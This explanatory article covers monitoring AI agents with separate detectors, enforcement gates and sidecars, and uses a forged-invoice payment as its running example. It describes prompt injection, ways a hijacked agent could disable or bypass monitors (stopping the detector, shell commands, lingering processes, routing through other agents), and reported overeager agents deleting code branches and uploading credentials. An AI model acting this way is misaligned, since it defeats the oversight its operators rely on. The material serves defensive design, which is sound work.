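# Monitoring AI agents with a separate detector and an enforcement gate

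## What the detector, the gate and the sidecar are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, for example to search a database, read a file, send a message or make a payment. These actions have effects outside the model, and some are hard to undo, so an organisation that runs an agent can add two programs, a detector and a gate. The detector observes the agent and estimates how suspicious or unusual its behaviour is, but does not stop any actions itself. The gate allows, holds or blocks each action before it takes effect. The detector often runs as a sidecar, a separate process deployed beside the agent.

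The detector, the gate and the sidecar are all older than AI agents. The gate goes back to military computer security in the early 1970s, and the sidecar comes from cloud software of the 2010s.

### A $50,000 payment, step by step

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, picks out the invoices and pays them. Then a forged invoice for $50,000 arrives, with a real supplier's name but the forger's bank account number.

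The language model at the centre of the agent only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot pay anyone itself. An ordinary program around it, the harness, places the e-mail in the model's input and acts on the model's output. If the model treats the invoice as due, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something outside the model. This one contains the name of the payment tool, followed by the account number, the amount and a reference. In the simplest kind of agent, the harness calls the bank's interface with the company's credentials and returns the bank's confirmation to the model as text. The $50,000 has then been paid without any component malfunctioning.

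The forger may have used prompt injection, which means placing text in the e-mail that the model follows as an instruction, such as "skip the usual check of bank details". But the e-mail may also contain only a plausible invoice. In that case the model did what its owner wanted, but relied on false information, and a detector that searches only for injected instructions will find none.

With the detector and the gate added, the harness no longer holds the bank credentials. It passes the tool call to the gate, where the payment waits. The detector receives a copy of the call and whatever record of the session its designers have given it, such as the e-mail, the earlier tool calls and perhaps the supplier's payment history. It uses these to compute a score, which is a number or level for the single action or for the whole session. The score might be 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the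 account is new and the amount is far above this supplier's usual bill. This would mean an 87% chance of fraud only if the detector were calibrated, so that 87% of the payments with this score were fraudulent. The detector then sends the gate a signal message, a structured record that contains the score and identifies the payment.

The gate can apply hard rules and thresholds. A hard rule is a fixed condition that applies whatever the score. If the company permits payments only to accounts on a list that a person maintains, the forged account fails the test. A threshold is the score at which the gate changes its decision. If the threshold is 0.5 for holding a payment and 0.95 for blocking it, the gate would hold this one until somebody in the accounts department had telephoned the supplier. The bank receives an instruction only if the gate allows the payment. Otherwise the harness receives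 a refusal or a notice of delay and passes it to the model as the result of the tool call.

The bank may well run its own fraud checks, but it receives a well-formed instruction with valid credentials from an established customer. It does not see the e-mail that prompted the instruction.

### The gate as a reference monitor

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that people with different security clearances had to share. It worried most about the "malicious user", a person with legitimate access who could write programs to attack the system from inside. An agent that acts on a forged invoice is in a similar position, because it can do harm without breaking in.

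*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a subject (a user or a program) to use an object (data, another program or a device) against a list of what that subject may do. The list can be a matrix, with subjects down the side, objects along the top and permitted operations in the cells. The invoice agent's row would have "read" under the accounts mailbox and "pay" under the accounts of approved suppliers.

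Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this idea. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check can defeat it. The system must always invoke it, so that no action can bypass the gate, a property usually called complete mediation. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can certify that it works in every case.

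The HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the time, did not meet these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, which left many references unchecked. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had also succeeded.

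*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes a related weakness that can easily recur with agents. In most systems of the time, a service function inside the operating system could not identify the program that had called it, so it could not check whether the request was proper. A payment service has the same problem if the agent and the human clerks share one set of company credentials.

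The size requirement is one reason for keeping a detector built on a language model out of the gate, since nobody can test such a model completely. A few lines of code that look up a payee and compare a number with a threshold can meet the requirement.

The reference monitor does not determine whether a permitted action is sensible. A company that takes on new suppliers every week may have to let its agent pay accounts nobody has seen before. The matrix then permits the $50,000 payment, and any objection to it has to be based on further evidence.

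### Enforcing, deciding and informing

Access-control standards have a place for such evidence. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing access policies, names a separate component for each part of the work:

- The policy enforcement point sends off a request for a decision and carries out the answer.
- The policy decision point evaluates the policy and gives that answer.
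- The policy information point supplies attribute values, which are facts about the subject, the resource, the action or the environment.
- The policy administration point creates the policy.

In the invoice example, the gate is both the enforcement point and the decision point, and the detector is an information point. The detector's score is an attribute of the proposed payment, like the amount and the payee, and the policy determines how the gate responds to it. The detector can therefore misjudge a payment but cannot itself release or stop it.

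An XACML decision can be Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. There is no value for a hold, but a designer who follows the standard could express a hold as a Deny with an obligation attached. OASIS defines an obligation as an operation that the enforcement point should perform along with the decision. Here the operation might be to open a case for the accounts department.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same division. Zero trust is an approach to security in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from the company network. The publication splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the connection at the enforcement point. The analyst firm KuppingerCole objects in *A Look at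 NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* that this split adds no value and can be confusing. Rose and colleagues allow a single service to do both jobs, which seems enough for a payment gate.

Their list of data sources is more useful to somebody designing a detector. The policy engine grants or refuses access using evidence from the state of the requesting device, reports of new attacks, identity records, and real-time or near-real-time activity logs. A detector reports a payment that looks odd much as a diagnostics system reports a laptop that lacks a security patch, and in both cases the component that receives the report also weighs other factors.

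Vendors of monitoring software for agents now use some of this vocabulary. In a September 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Coralogix chief executive Ariel Assaraf described his company's pattern. A policy enforcement point sits between the agent and its tools and evaluates each proposed action against the agent's identity, the target, the environment, the class of data and the current authorisation. Read-only queries may pass automatically, write operations may need approval, and the enforcement point can block destructive actions. Assaraf also said that a system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of a model's input, can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. By that standard, a line in the invoice agent's prompt that forbids payments to new accounts is not a gate. Assaraf was describing his own company's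 product, and he explained how his team tests the pattern but gave no results.

The zero-trust list also includes a security information and event management system, which collects security records for later analysis. The organisation uses this analysis to refine its policies and to warn of possible attacks. Security engineers similarly distinguish intrusion detection systems, which raise alerts, from intrusion prevention systems, which can also act on what they find, for instance by dropping a connection.

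Without a gate, a detector can alert a person to the forged invoice but can't itself stop the payment. If the alert comes after the bank has executed the transfer, the company can only try to get its money back. When a gate holds the payment until the detector returns a score, the detector becomes part of a prevention system, and its speed then matters as much as its accuracy.

### The sidecar as a software pattern

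*Design Patterns for Container-based Distributed Systems* (Burns and Oppenheimer, 2016) describes the sidecar as the most common way of combining containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and separates it from other programs on the same machine. A sidecar is a second container that runs on the same machine as the main one and extends it. In the paper's example, a web server writes its logs to the local disk, and a sidecar collects and streams them to a storage system. The sidecar originally had nothing to do with security, but a detector that reads an agent's log and sends out scores is similar.

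Burns and Oppenheimer gave five reasons for using a separate container instead of adding code to the main one. Three apply to a detector with little change. A separate team can build and test the detector, the same detector can run beside many different agents, and the team can upgrade it or roll it back independently of the agent. The team must then test every combination of versions that might occur in production.

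The remaining two reasons fit a detector badly. The first is that the operator can control how much computing power each container gets, so that the log saver uses only the processor time the web server doesn't need. A log can wait for that time, but a supplier's payment waiting at a gate to be scored should not have to. The second is that failures stay contained, so the web server keeps serving if the log saver crashes. For an agent, this means that it can keep making payments while nothing scores them. The arrangement then fails open, meaning it lets actions through when the detector gives no answer. To make it fail closed, so that payments stop, the designer has to write that rule into the gate.

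The sidecar is also less isolated from the main container than the word "container" suggests. According to O'Reilly's *The Sidecar Pattern*, a chapter of a book on distributed systems, the two containers share parts of the filesystem, the hostname and the network, among other things. Burns and Oppenheimer call such containers symbiotic. They were describing cooperating programs and did not consider a main container that might try to mislead its sidecar.

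Their paper uses "ambassador" rather than "sidecar" for a container that relays communication to and from the main container. In their example, an application connects to what looks like one memory cache on its own machine, and the ambassador spreads the requests over many caches elsewhere. A component that intercepts an agent's tool calls and forwards only some of them is more like an ambassador than like the log saver, but outside that paper people also call such a component a "sidecar".

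### When the sidecar is itself the gate

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, University of Chicago, August 2026) uses the word in this second sense. In its design, each agent is paired with a sidecar, and all the agent's dealings with the outside must pass through it. A control plane, in a trusted zone that the agents cannot reach, holds the company's policies and distributes them to the sidecars, but takes no part in individual decisions. It sends out access lists, rules on the use of personal data, sensitivity labels, risk thresholds, routing policies and a choice of approved models for judging context.

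Inside the sidecar, an agent policy gateway intercepts every external action, including tool calls, memory operations, file access and network traffic. A request classifier, also called the policy router, then routes the action by its type, its risk and the sensitivity of the resource. Clear-cut cases go to a deterministic engine, which applies fixed rules such as tool permissions and rate limits. Cases that depend on context go to a semantic engine, which gathers the user's intent, the current task, and the agent's role, permissions and recent interactions, then decides whether to allow, deny or modify the action or escalate it to a person. The gateway carries out the decision before the action can take effect, and the system keeps a record.

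The forged invoice would enter this system unchecked, because the sidecar filters only what an agent sends out. Tran and colleagues leave filtering incoming traffic to future work and expect it to be much harder. The $50,000 tool call would then reach the gateway, where the router would presumably treat a payment of that size as risky and pass the call to the semantic engine. The engine would compare the call with the agent's task and, if the engine worked well, escalate the call to the accounts department.

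A scoring sidecar sends a number to a separate gate, which holds the thresholds and hard rules. In the Chicago design, the sidecar itself makes the estimate, decides what to do and enforces the decision, while policy is written outside it.

According to the published description, the router sends each payment to one of the two engines, so a payment sent to the semantic engine is not separately checked against the fixed rules. The semantic engine considers the agent's permissions as one factor among several. A builder who wants the list of permitted payees to apply regardless of context would do better to run the fixed rules on every payment and then add the semantic check.

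A semantic engine that relies on a model also fails Anderson's size requirement because it is too large to verify, although the gateway and the deterministic engine could be small enough. Tran and colleagues criticise earlier defences for delegating norms to a model, which leaves enforcement probabilistic. They propose turning the norms into a function that checks the sender, the recipient, the task and the data labels each time information moves. It is unclear how far their semantic engine avoids the same criticism, because the control plane supplies it with approved models. They also concede that an attacker may manipulate the context that the agent supplies. In the invoice example, the attacker could get the agent to describe the bill as a routine one from a known supplier. The paper offers a reference design without measurements, so it does not show how often such an engine would catch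 a forged invoice.

An evaluator can find out which kind of "sidecar" a product has by stopping the sidecar process and attempting a payment. If the payment still reaches the bank, the sidecar either only observes or is a gate that the agent can bypass. If the payment doesn't reach the bank, either the sidecar is the gate or a separate gate blocks payments that have no score. In the invoice example, the sidecar holds only the detector, and the gate is a separate service in front of the bank's interface.

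## Why the agent, the detector and the gate are kept apart

Running the detector and the gate as separate services gives the company two more programs to maintain, and a payment may have to wait while a message passes between them. One reason to accept these drawbacks is that the agent can depart from its owner's policy because of text it reads or how it was trained.

### From an unreliable agent to two separations

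Outside text can redirect an agent because the model takes in instructions and data together. An operating system gives each process its own memory so that one program cannot see another's data. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), current agents have no deliberate equivalent, so tools called one after another leave their results in the same model context. The text of the forged invoice can therefore still be in that context when the model writes the payment call.

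An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Its coding agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model tried to help but went further than the user intended. The article also lists honest mistakes, prompt injection and misaligned models, which pursue their own goals, as possible causes. Anthropic said it was not seeing misaligned models in practice at the time. An overeager invoice agent might pay the $50,000 because the e-mail says the bill is overdue.

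A check on an agent is useful only if it still works after the agent has gone wrong, so the agent must not be able to edit it, skip it or persuade it to approve an action. A rule in the agent's own prompt is especially weak, since the same model reads the rule and decides whether to follow it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 proposed operations five times. The models let through 78.1% of the explicitly dangerous ones.

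Jing's headline results count a request for approval as an execution, on the assumption that the agent would grant its own request, so they overstate the danger for a company where a clerk answers the requests. But even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model's repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

Jing then tested a gate outside the model, using 117 dangerous commands disguised to get past it. With no gate, 98.3% of them succeeded. A gate that matched strings of text cut this to 43.6%, and a fuller version with structured requests and an audit record cut it to 30.8%. An operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files a program can touch, cut it to 7.7%. That figure comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour, and a run on the real sandbox with 66 usable cases gave 7.6%. The gate, its policy file and its records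 were outside the area the agent could write to. Jing assumed this boundary held and did not test a gate the agent could edit, so the results support having an external gate but do not measure what its isolation adds.

Putting the detector out of the agent's reach doesn't protect it from the agent's text. The detector has to read the tool call and usually part of the session, so it may read hostile text. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that the agent may be fully authorised to take the action that carries this text to the detector. For example, the agent might save a supplier's document that contains a sentence addressed to the detector, and save it in the correct folder.

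A component that reads hostile text should not also have the power to act. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the language model that reviews actions in its security gateway for coding agents. A model that can read code and judge intent well enough to review actions is also a valuable target for attackers. *ClawSentry* therefore gives the model read-only tools and leaves the decision to the gateway, so a subverted review lowers the quality of the evidence rather than changing the state of the host.

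The agent must not control the detector or the gate, because the agent may be what has gone wrong. The detector must not control the gate either, because the text that misled the agent may also have misled the detector.

### What an attacker gains in each of four cases

In the invoice example, where only the gate holds the bank credentials, the forger's gain depends on which part fails.

| What fails | What the forger gains | What happens to the $50,000 | What still limits the loss |
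|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is hijacked | Control over the tool calls it proposes and the text it writes | The payment waits at the gate | The payee list, the score and the clerk who checks held payments |
| The detector is misled | A low score for the forged payment, or high scores for honest ones | The gate refuses it if there is a payee list, and otherwise may pay it | Hard rules, provided that a low score cannot override them |
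| The channel to the gate is cut | No score reaches the gate | The gate pays if it fails open and holds the money if it fails closed | Hard rules and the gate's rule for missing scores |
| The gate is compromised | The bank credentials and control over every decision | The forger can have it paid, and can order further payments | The bank's own checks and limits |

A forger who controls the agent can keep trying, for instance by splitting the $50,000 payment into ten payments of $5,000. The gate or the harness should therefore count refusals. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode stops the model and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

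A single forged e-mail can hijack the agent and mislead the detector at the same time, since both may read it. Only the hard rules can then block a fraudulent payment. A company that lets its agent pay new accounts cannot restrict payments to a list of approved payees, so it needs another fixed condition, such as a low limit on the first payment to any account.

A forger can also benefit from misleading the detector into giving honest bills high scores. The accounts department then has to clear a long queue of held payments, and the clerks may stop looking closely. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic reports that people who face many such requests stop paying close attention.

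A compromised gate is by far the worst case, because nothing else in the company's system stands between it and the bank. The gate should therefore read as little outside text as possible. It needs the payee, the amount, the score and the payment ID, but not the e-mail.

### Inside the host or outside it

Security engineers faced an older form of this problem when they monitored ordinary computers. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes the trade-off between two places to put a monitor. A monitor that runs on the computer it watches can see that computer's processes, files and memory, but an intruder who takes over the operating system can hide activity from the monitor or make it report false data. A monitor on the network keeps working after such a takeover, but it sees only traffic, so an intruder can more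 easily hide their activity.

Their answer relied on a virtual machine monitor, a thin layer of software that runs simulated computers on a physical one. They ran the watched system inside a simulated computer and put the detector outside it. This arrangement has three useful properties:

- **Isolation:** software inside the simulated computer cannot reach the detector, even if an intruder controls all of it.
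- **Inspection:** the detector can read the simulated computer's entire memory, its processor registers and the state of its devices.
- **Interposition:** the layer can intercept certain operations, such as an attempt to change protected memory, and suspend the machine before they take effect.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire. It had access only to the watched system's raw memory and hardware state, so it used a library to translate these into operating-system terms, such as a list of running processes. A policy engine then applied the checks. One check compared the processes that the watched system reported through its own tools with those Livewire found in memory. This check worked well against rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's activity. Another check protected the kernel, the core of the operating system, and prevented the tested kernel backdoors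 from installing themselves.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum treated all data from the watched machine as "tainted", because it might mislead or crash the detector. The translation library handled most of this data, so they ran the library as a separate process that could do little except inspect the machine. If the process hung, the policy engine could kill and restart it. They wanted a compromised detector to cause, at worst, a denial of service on the machine it watched, whereas a compromise of the layer underneath would be catastrophic. Livewire's policy engine could also suspend or reboot the machine, so Livewire separated detection from enforcement less fully than the invoice example does. But Livewire had administrative control only over the machine it monitored.

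Isolation and interposition carry over well to agents. A gate between the agent and the bank can stop a payment whatever state the agent is in. Inspection carries over only in part, because a record of messages and tool calls doesn't fully show why the model chose to make a payment.

Even a detector with a full view from outside can be misled if the watched system writes the data. *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, by Srivastava, Singh and Giffin, demonstrated this against XenAccess, a public library for inspecting virtual machines. A detector built on XenAccess identified loaded operating system modules by reading a list in the watched machine's memory. The paper's malicious module removed itself from the list and kept running, so the detector missed it. The researchers concluded that "systems require an honest view of the monitored object". Their own tool compared programs' requests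 to the operating system with the hardware activity that followed. It caught a keystroke logger and slowed applications by 0% to 25%.

The invoice agent's description of a payment, such as "routine bill from a known supplier", deserves as little trust as that list. A detector can compare the description with the account number in the tool call and the bank details the company held before the e-mail arrived.

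### What the agent must not control

Brömme sets out isolation requirements for monitoring agents, as part of a design called A-IDS, for agentic-process intrusion detection system. The monitored process must have no authority to modify five parts of the monitor. In the invoice example, each of them would be useful to a forger who had hijacked the agent:

- The policy baseline is the record of what ought to happen, such as a telephone call to the supplier before the first payment to a new account. The agent could delete the call from it.
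- The configuration determines how the monitor runs. The agent could switch off the check for new accounts.
- The credentials identify the monitor to other systems. The agent could use them to send the gate a low score of its own.
- The evidence store holds the records. The agent could remove the forged e-mail after the payment.
- The execution state determines whether the monitor is running at all. The agent could stop it just before sending the tool call.

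Records should also pass only from the agent to the monitor, and the agent should have no way to control the monitor. This does not protect the monitor from hostile content in the records. As Brömme puts it, "Isolation bounds authority, not trust." If such content manipulates the monitor's assessment, that assessment can still affect the outcome wherever the rules let it count as evidence.

The components that observe actions also should not rewrite the expectations, and the monitor should not change its own detection policy in response to the actions it observes. Otherwise, a forger could send a few small invoices before the $50,000 bill, and a detector that updated its definition of a normal payment after each one might come to treat the forger's account as ordinary.

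A-IDS is an untested conceptual design. Brömme's paper is a working draft with no implementation or detection results, and it describes the design's properties as intended rather than proven. The isolation requirements are persuasive mainly because they match long experience with intrusion detection, and a builder still has to check that each boundary holds. Jing's sandbox, for example, blocked the agent from writing outside its workspace but let it delete a file on a different disk volume without any warning. If the payee list had been on that volume, an agent that could not edit it might still have been able to delete it.

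The detector's access should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task requires. The invoice detector needs to read the tool call, the session record and the supplier's payment history. It does not need the bank credentials, write access to the payee list, or the ability to send e-mail. Its read access should also be limited, because a detector that can read every supplier's records and connect to the internet could leak those records if an attacker manipulated it.

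Wang and colleagues build this limit into the reviewer's tools. When the reviewer examines a package of instructions and scripts that an agent wants to use, it can list, read and search the files, but it can't change or run anything or use the network. The operator can add specialised instructions for reviewing an agent's actions, but the gateway checks the tools they specify against a fixed read-only list, so added instructions can't give the reviewer new powers. Brömme would also split the detector into two parts. Hardened code would capture and standardise the records, and an isolated language model would provide only an assessment.

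### Whether one component would do

A single component that both scores and decides would be simpler and would save a message. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to this, with a classifier separate from the agent that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and whose yes or no determines whether an action goes ahead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans use this mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user has chosen another default.

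In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, but it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Fixed rules allow some safe actions before the classifier sees them, but the published description includes no further check on actions the classifier passes, so a miss means the action runs. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Combining the detector and the gate is easier to justify where mistakes are easy to reverse. A programmer can often undo a bad edit from version control, but a company may never recover $50,000 sent to a forger's account.

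If the detector uses a language model, merging it with the gate would probably save little time, because the model call is likely to take most of the time and the combined component would still have to make it. Jing's gate took only 0.83 milliseconds to find a recent approval in a record of 50,000 lines. Running fixed rules first probably saves more time than merging would. Wang and colleagues counted 1,150 calls to a reviewing model for 8,310 events, or 13.8%, because fixed rules settled most of the events.

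Simplicity is a better argument for combining the components, because separate ones can disagree. Jing's full system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, and none of these refusals came from the gate's own rules. The gate permitted work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox did not let the agent write there. A payment system could have the same trouble if a clerk added a new supplier to the gate's list and nobody updated the detector's records. The supplier's first bill would then be held for no good reason.

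### Separate processes that fail together

Two separate processes may share a weakness that defeats both. Brömme warns that distinct sources of evidence are not necessarily independent. Independence also depends on who controls each source, how each is authenticated and protected, and whether the same fault could affect both.

A detector that runs on the same model as the agent can share its weaknesses. Claude Code's classifier and the agent it checks both run on Anthropic's models, so text that manipulates one might also manipulate the other. The classifier doesn't read tool results, which keeps much hostile text away from it, but Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent may still get past the classifier.

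Wang and colleagues tested their gateway with reviewing models from five providers, and between 11.11% and 17.24% of attacks succeeded, depending on the reviewer. The attacks came from a published benchmark, where 33.5% to 49.7% succeeded against five unprotected agents. These results suggest that the gateway doesn't depend on one particular reviewer. They provide little evidence about weaknesses shared by the agent and the reviewer, because the attacks were written without knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knew about it could keep adjusting an input, such as a forged invoice, until it fooled both the agent and the reviewer.

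Using different models may not help if they rely on the same evidence. A plausible forged invoice with no hidden instruction can fool any model that has only the e-mail as evidence. Checking the invoice against supplier records that the forger can't alter would add more protection here than using a model from a second developer.

A shared host is another weakness, because an attacker who controls its operating system can alter both the agent and its sidecar. Wang and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model. Garfinkel and Rosenblum assumed that the layer beneath the operating system was simple enough to get right, and cited two examples of around 30,000 lines of code each. In the invoice example, the company can keep the detector beside the agent but run the gate on another machine. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can then falsify or stop the scores, but does not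 get the bank credentials.

The same administrator may also control the agent, the detector and the gate. If one login can edit the payee list, change the thresholds and restart the detector, a forger who steals that login needs no other access. For high-impact changes, Brömme suggests separate keys, approval by several people or independent review.

Other agents can also undo the separation. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can route requests through each other to get round the rule that a person cannot approve their own request. Suppose the company has a second agent that registers new suppliers. If the invoice agent can ask it to add the forger's account to the payee list, the gate will apply its hard rule correctly and still let the payment to the forger through. Jing's tests did not cover agents that work together this way.

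### The interface as a target

Each separation also creates a connection that an attacker can try to exploit. An early version of Jing's system approved a description of an action but did not check the file that would actually run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. In the invoice example, this would be like getting a $400 bill approved and then using the approval for the $50,000 payment. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. After Jing made the system check the file's exact contents again before running it, none of the seven ran. Another version accepted approvals that had already been used, until Jing made each approval valid only once. The benchmark exposed both faults, which design review had missed.

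The link between the detector and the gate has a similar weakness. Anyone who can write to it can send the gate a false low score, which has the same effect as misleading the detector.

Keeping the interface narrow reduces this risk. Garfinkel and Rosenblum recommended that the detector communicate with the virtual machine layer through messages rather than run as a library inside it, so that a compromised detector would be less likely to bring down the layer too. A gate that accepts only a score, a payment identifier and proof of the sender gives an attacker few ways to manipulate it. If the gate also passed the detector's written explanation to a language model that made the decision, text the forger put in the invoice could reach that model through the explanation.

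## Placing the gate so that actions cannot go round it

A gate can stop only the actions that reach it. Suppose the company puts a gate in front of the invoice agent's payment tool. The agent also has a shell, a tool that runs any command on its machine, because it needs to unpack attachments and convert scanned invoices. If the shell can connect to the bank's interface, and a file on that machine contains the bank credentials, the agent can send the $50,000 with one command. The gate never checks that command because it doesn't go through the payment tool.

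The gate works as designed in this case, but the arrangement does not check every action, so it lacks complete mediation. Where a gate is placed largely determines how much of an agent's activity passes through it.

### Five positions for a gate

Many agents use tool servers, which are separate programs that carry out tool calls, often over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A gateway sits between the harness and these servers. It receives the whole request, so it can compare a payment's payee with a list and its amount with a limit. It misses anything that doesn't travel over that connection, such as a shell command or a call to a tool server that the harness runs on its own machine. An agent can't easily switch off a gateway on another machine, but anyone who can edit the harness's configuration may be able to connect the harness directly to a tool server.

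The harness's own permission hooks, which run a check before the harness carries out a tool call, are closer to the model. They cover both local and remote tools, and their checks can take the earlier session into account. For a shell command, though, a hook receives only the text. If the command is "python convert.py", the hook doesn't detect the connection to the bank that the script opens. And if the shell can write to the harness's settings, the agent may be able to remove the hook.

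Hooks can also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five have an approval step that should pause the agent until a person decides. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch of work that had asked for approval, while an action in a parallel branch still ran. If the model asked for a clerk's approval and made the payment in the same step, the payment could go through before the clerk decided.

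In Khan's tests with live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, and every time a model produced a plan of this shape. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear, but an injected instruction could reliably trigger it. Khan's remedy, an external gate called SoundGate, holds every action until the decision arrives and adds about a millisecond to each. It blocked every violation in the tests, provided that all actions go through it.

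A policy engine can also run as a library inside the agent's process, where it applies written rules to the values in a tool call. Like a hook, it misses anything a tool does after starting. It is also the easiest control to tamper with, because a malicious tool running in the same process may be able to change the engine's memory.

Developers often have to add such rules themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of the default settings in LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. These settings control which tools an agent can call and what format the arguments must have, but leave the developer to decide whether a particular call is authorised. In a test with a mock payment system, an unauthorised payout went through without a guard, but a guard at the tool call refused the identical request. The guard also refused a payment whose amount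 was NaN ("not a number"). A rule that only refuses amounts above a limit would let this payment through, because the test of whether NaN is above the limit comes out false.

A control in the kernel is much harder to avoid, because programs have to go through the kernel to open files, start other programs or connect to the network. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to load small programs into the kernel that record or block these operations. Such a control can detect the script's connection to the bank no matter which tool started the script. But it detects an address and a process rather than a payee and an amount, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can unload it, so the agent must not have those rights.

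*ActPlane* (2026) describes one such control. In its developers' tests, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it on 361 safety tasks, and slowed the agent by 1.9% to 8.4%. *AgentBouncer* (2026) is designed to supply the context that kernel requests lack. A preset profile decides common requests, and a language model decides the rest using the task and the tool call. The system reuses each decision when the same request recurs in that run. This saves time but can be risky for payments. If the stored decision covers only the bank's address, approving a $400 bill could also let the $50,000 payment through.

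A gate in the kernel can still have gaps. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate whose author claimed it mediated all 123 paths but later withdrew the claim. The gate covered the functions and tools offered to agents, but six paths through ordinary system calls had no check.

The last position is on separate hardware, such as a network card with its own processor. The gate can then inspect or block traffic that leaves the machine through the card, even if an intruder takes over the operating system. It can't detect actions that stay inside the machine unless it can also read the machine's memory. Only the people who administer the card should be able to switch the gate off.

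### What guardscope measured

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared most of these positions, but not separate hardware. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for controlling those paths. One design had no control. Three used a gateway: one on its own, one with a block on direct network connections, and one that also routed local tool servers through the gateway. Of the other four, one used the harness's hooks, one combined hooks with a gateway, one used an in-process policy engine, and one used the kernel.

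The researchers then worked out which paths each design should check, and the table gives their results for the main designs. The hooks, the hooks with a gateway and the in-process engine share a column because their results were the same. "Blocked" means something outside the policy, such as a firewall, stops the action, and "depends" means the result varies with the installation.

| Path | Gateway alone | Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | Hooks or in-process engine | Kernel |
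|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool runs inside the harness and changes only its memory | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| A tool's own code opens a file or connection | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The harness starts a shell or another program | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| The harness or a program it started connects directly to the network | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
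| A helper program on the same machine acts or passes on a request | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The harness calls a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| The harness calls a local tool server through pipes | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| The harness calls a local tool server another way | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| A tool itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
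| The agent delegates work to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| The harness gives a job to a scheduler or background service | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| A process keeps running after the tool call ends | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| The harness acts on the model's output without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| The harness sends a tool server a request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
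| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

Five paths bypass every design except the kernel one. They are direct operations by a tool's code, local helpers, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive the tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. For example, an invoice agent could start a script that waits until the tool call has finished and then contacts the bank. A hook would check the command that started the script, but not what the script did later.

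To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each design. The actions covered four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through local pipes, direct operations by a tool's code, and direct network connections. The test program replayed the actions without a language model, so they didn't vary between runs. Each run began only after the control had blocked a forbidden action. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and the researchers compared its records with the control's log, so they didn't have to rely on that log alone to know what the control had checked or stopped.

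When it ran alone, the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked only HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct connections also made the two direct network actions fail, which kernel records confirmed. Routing the local tool servers through the gateway let it check tool calls made through pipes as well. The hooks and the in-process engine checked tool calls over both HTTP and pipes, but file writes, new processes, direct connections and access to credentials bypassed them.

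Hooks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions. Combining them let the company judge each tool call using both the session and the request sent over the network, but did not cover any more actions. According to the analysis, five paths bypass every design below the kernel, so no combination of those designs would check them.

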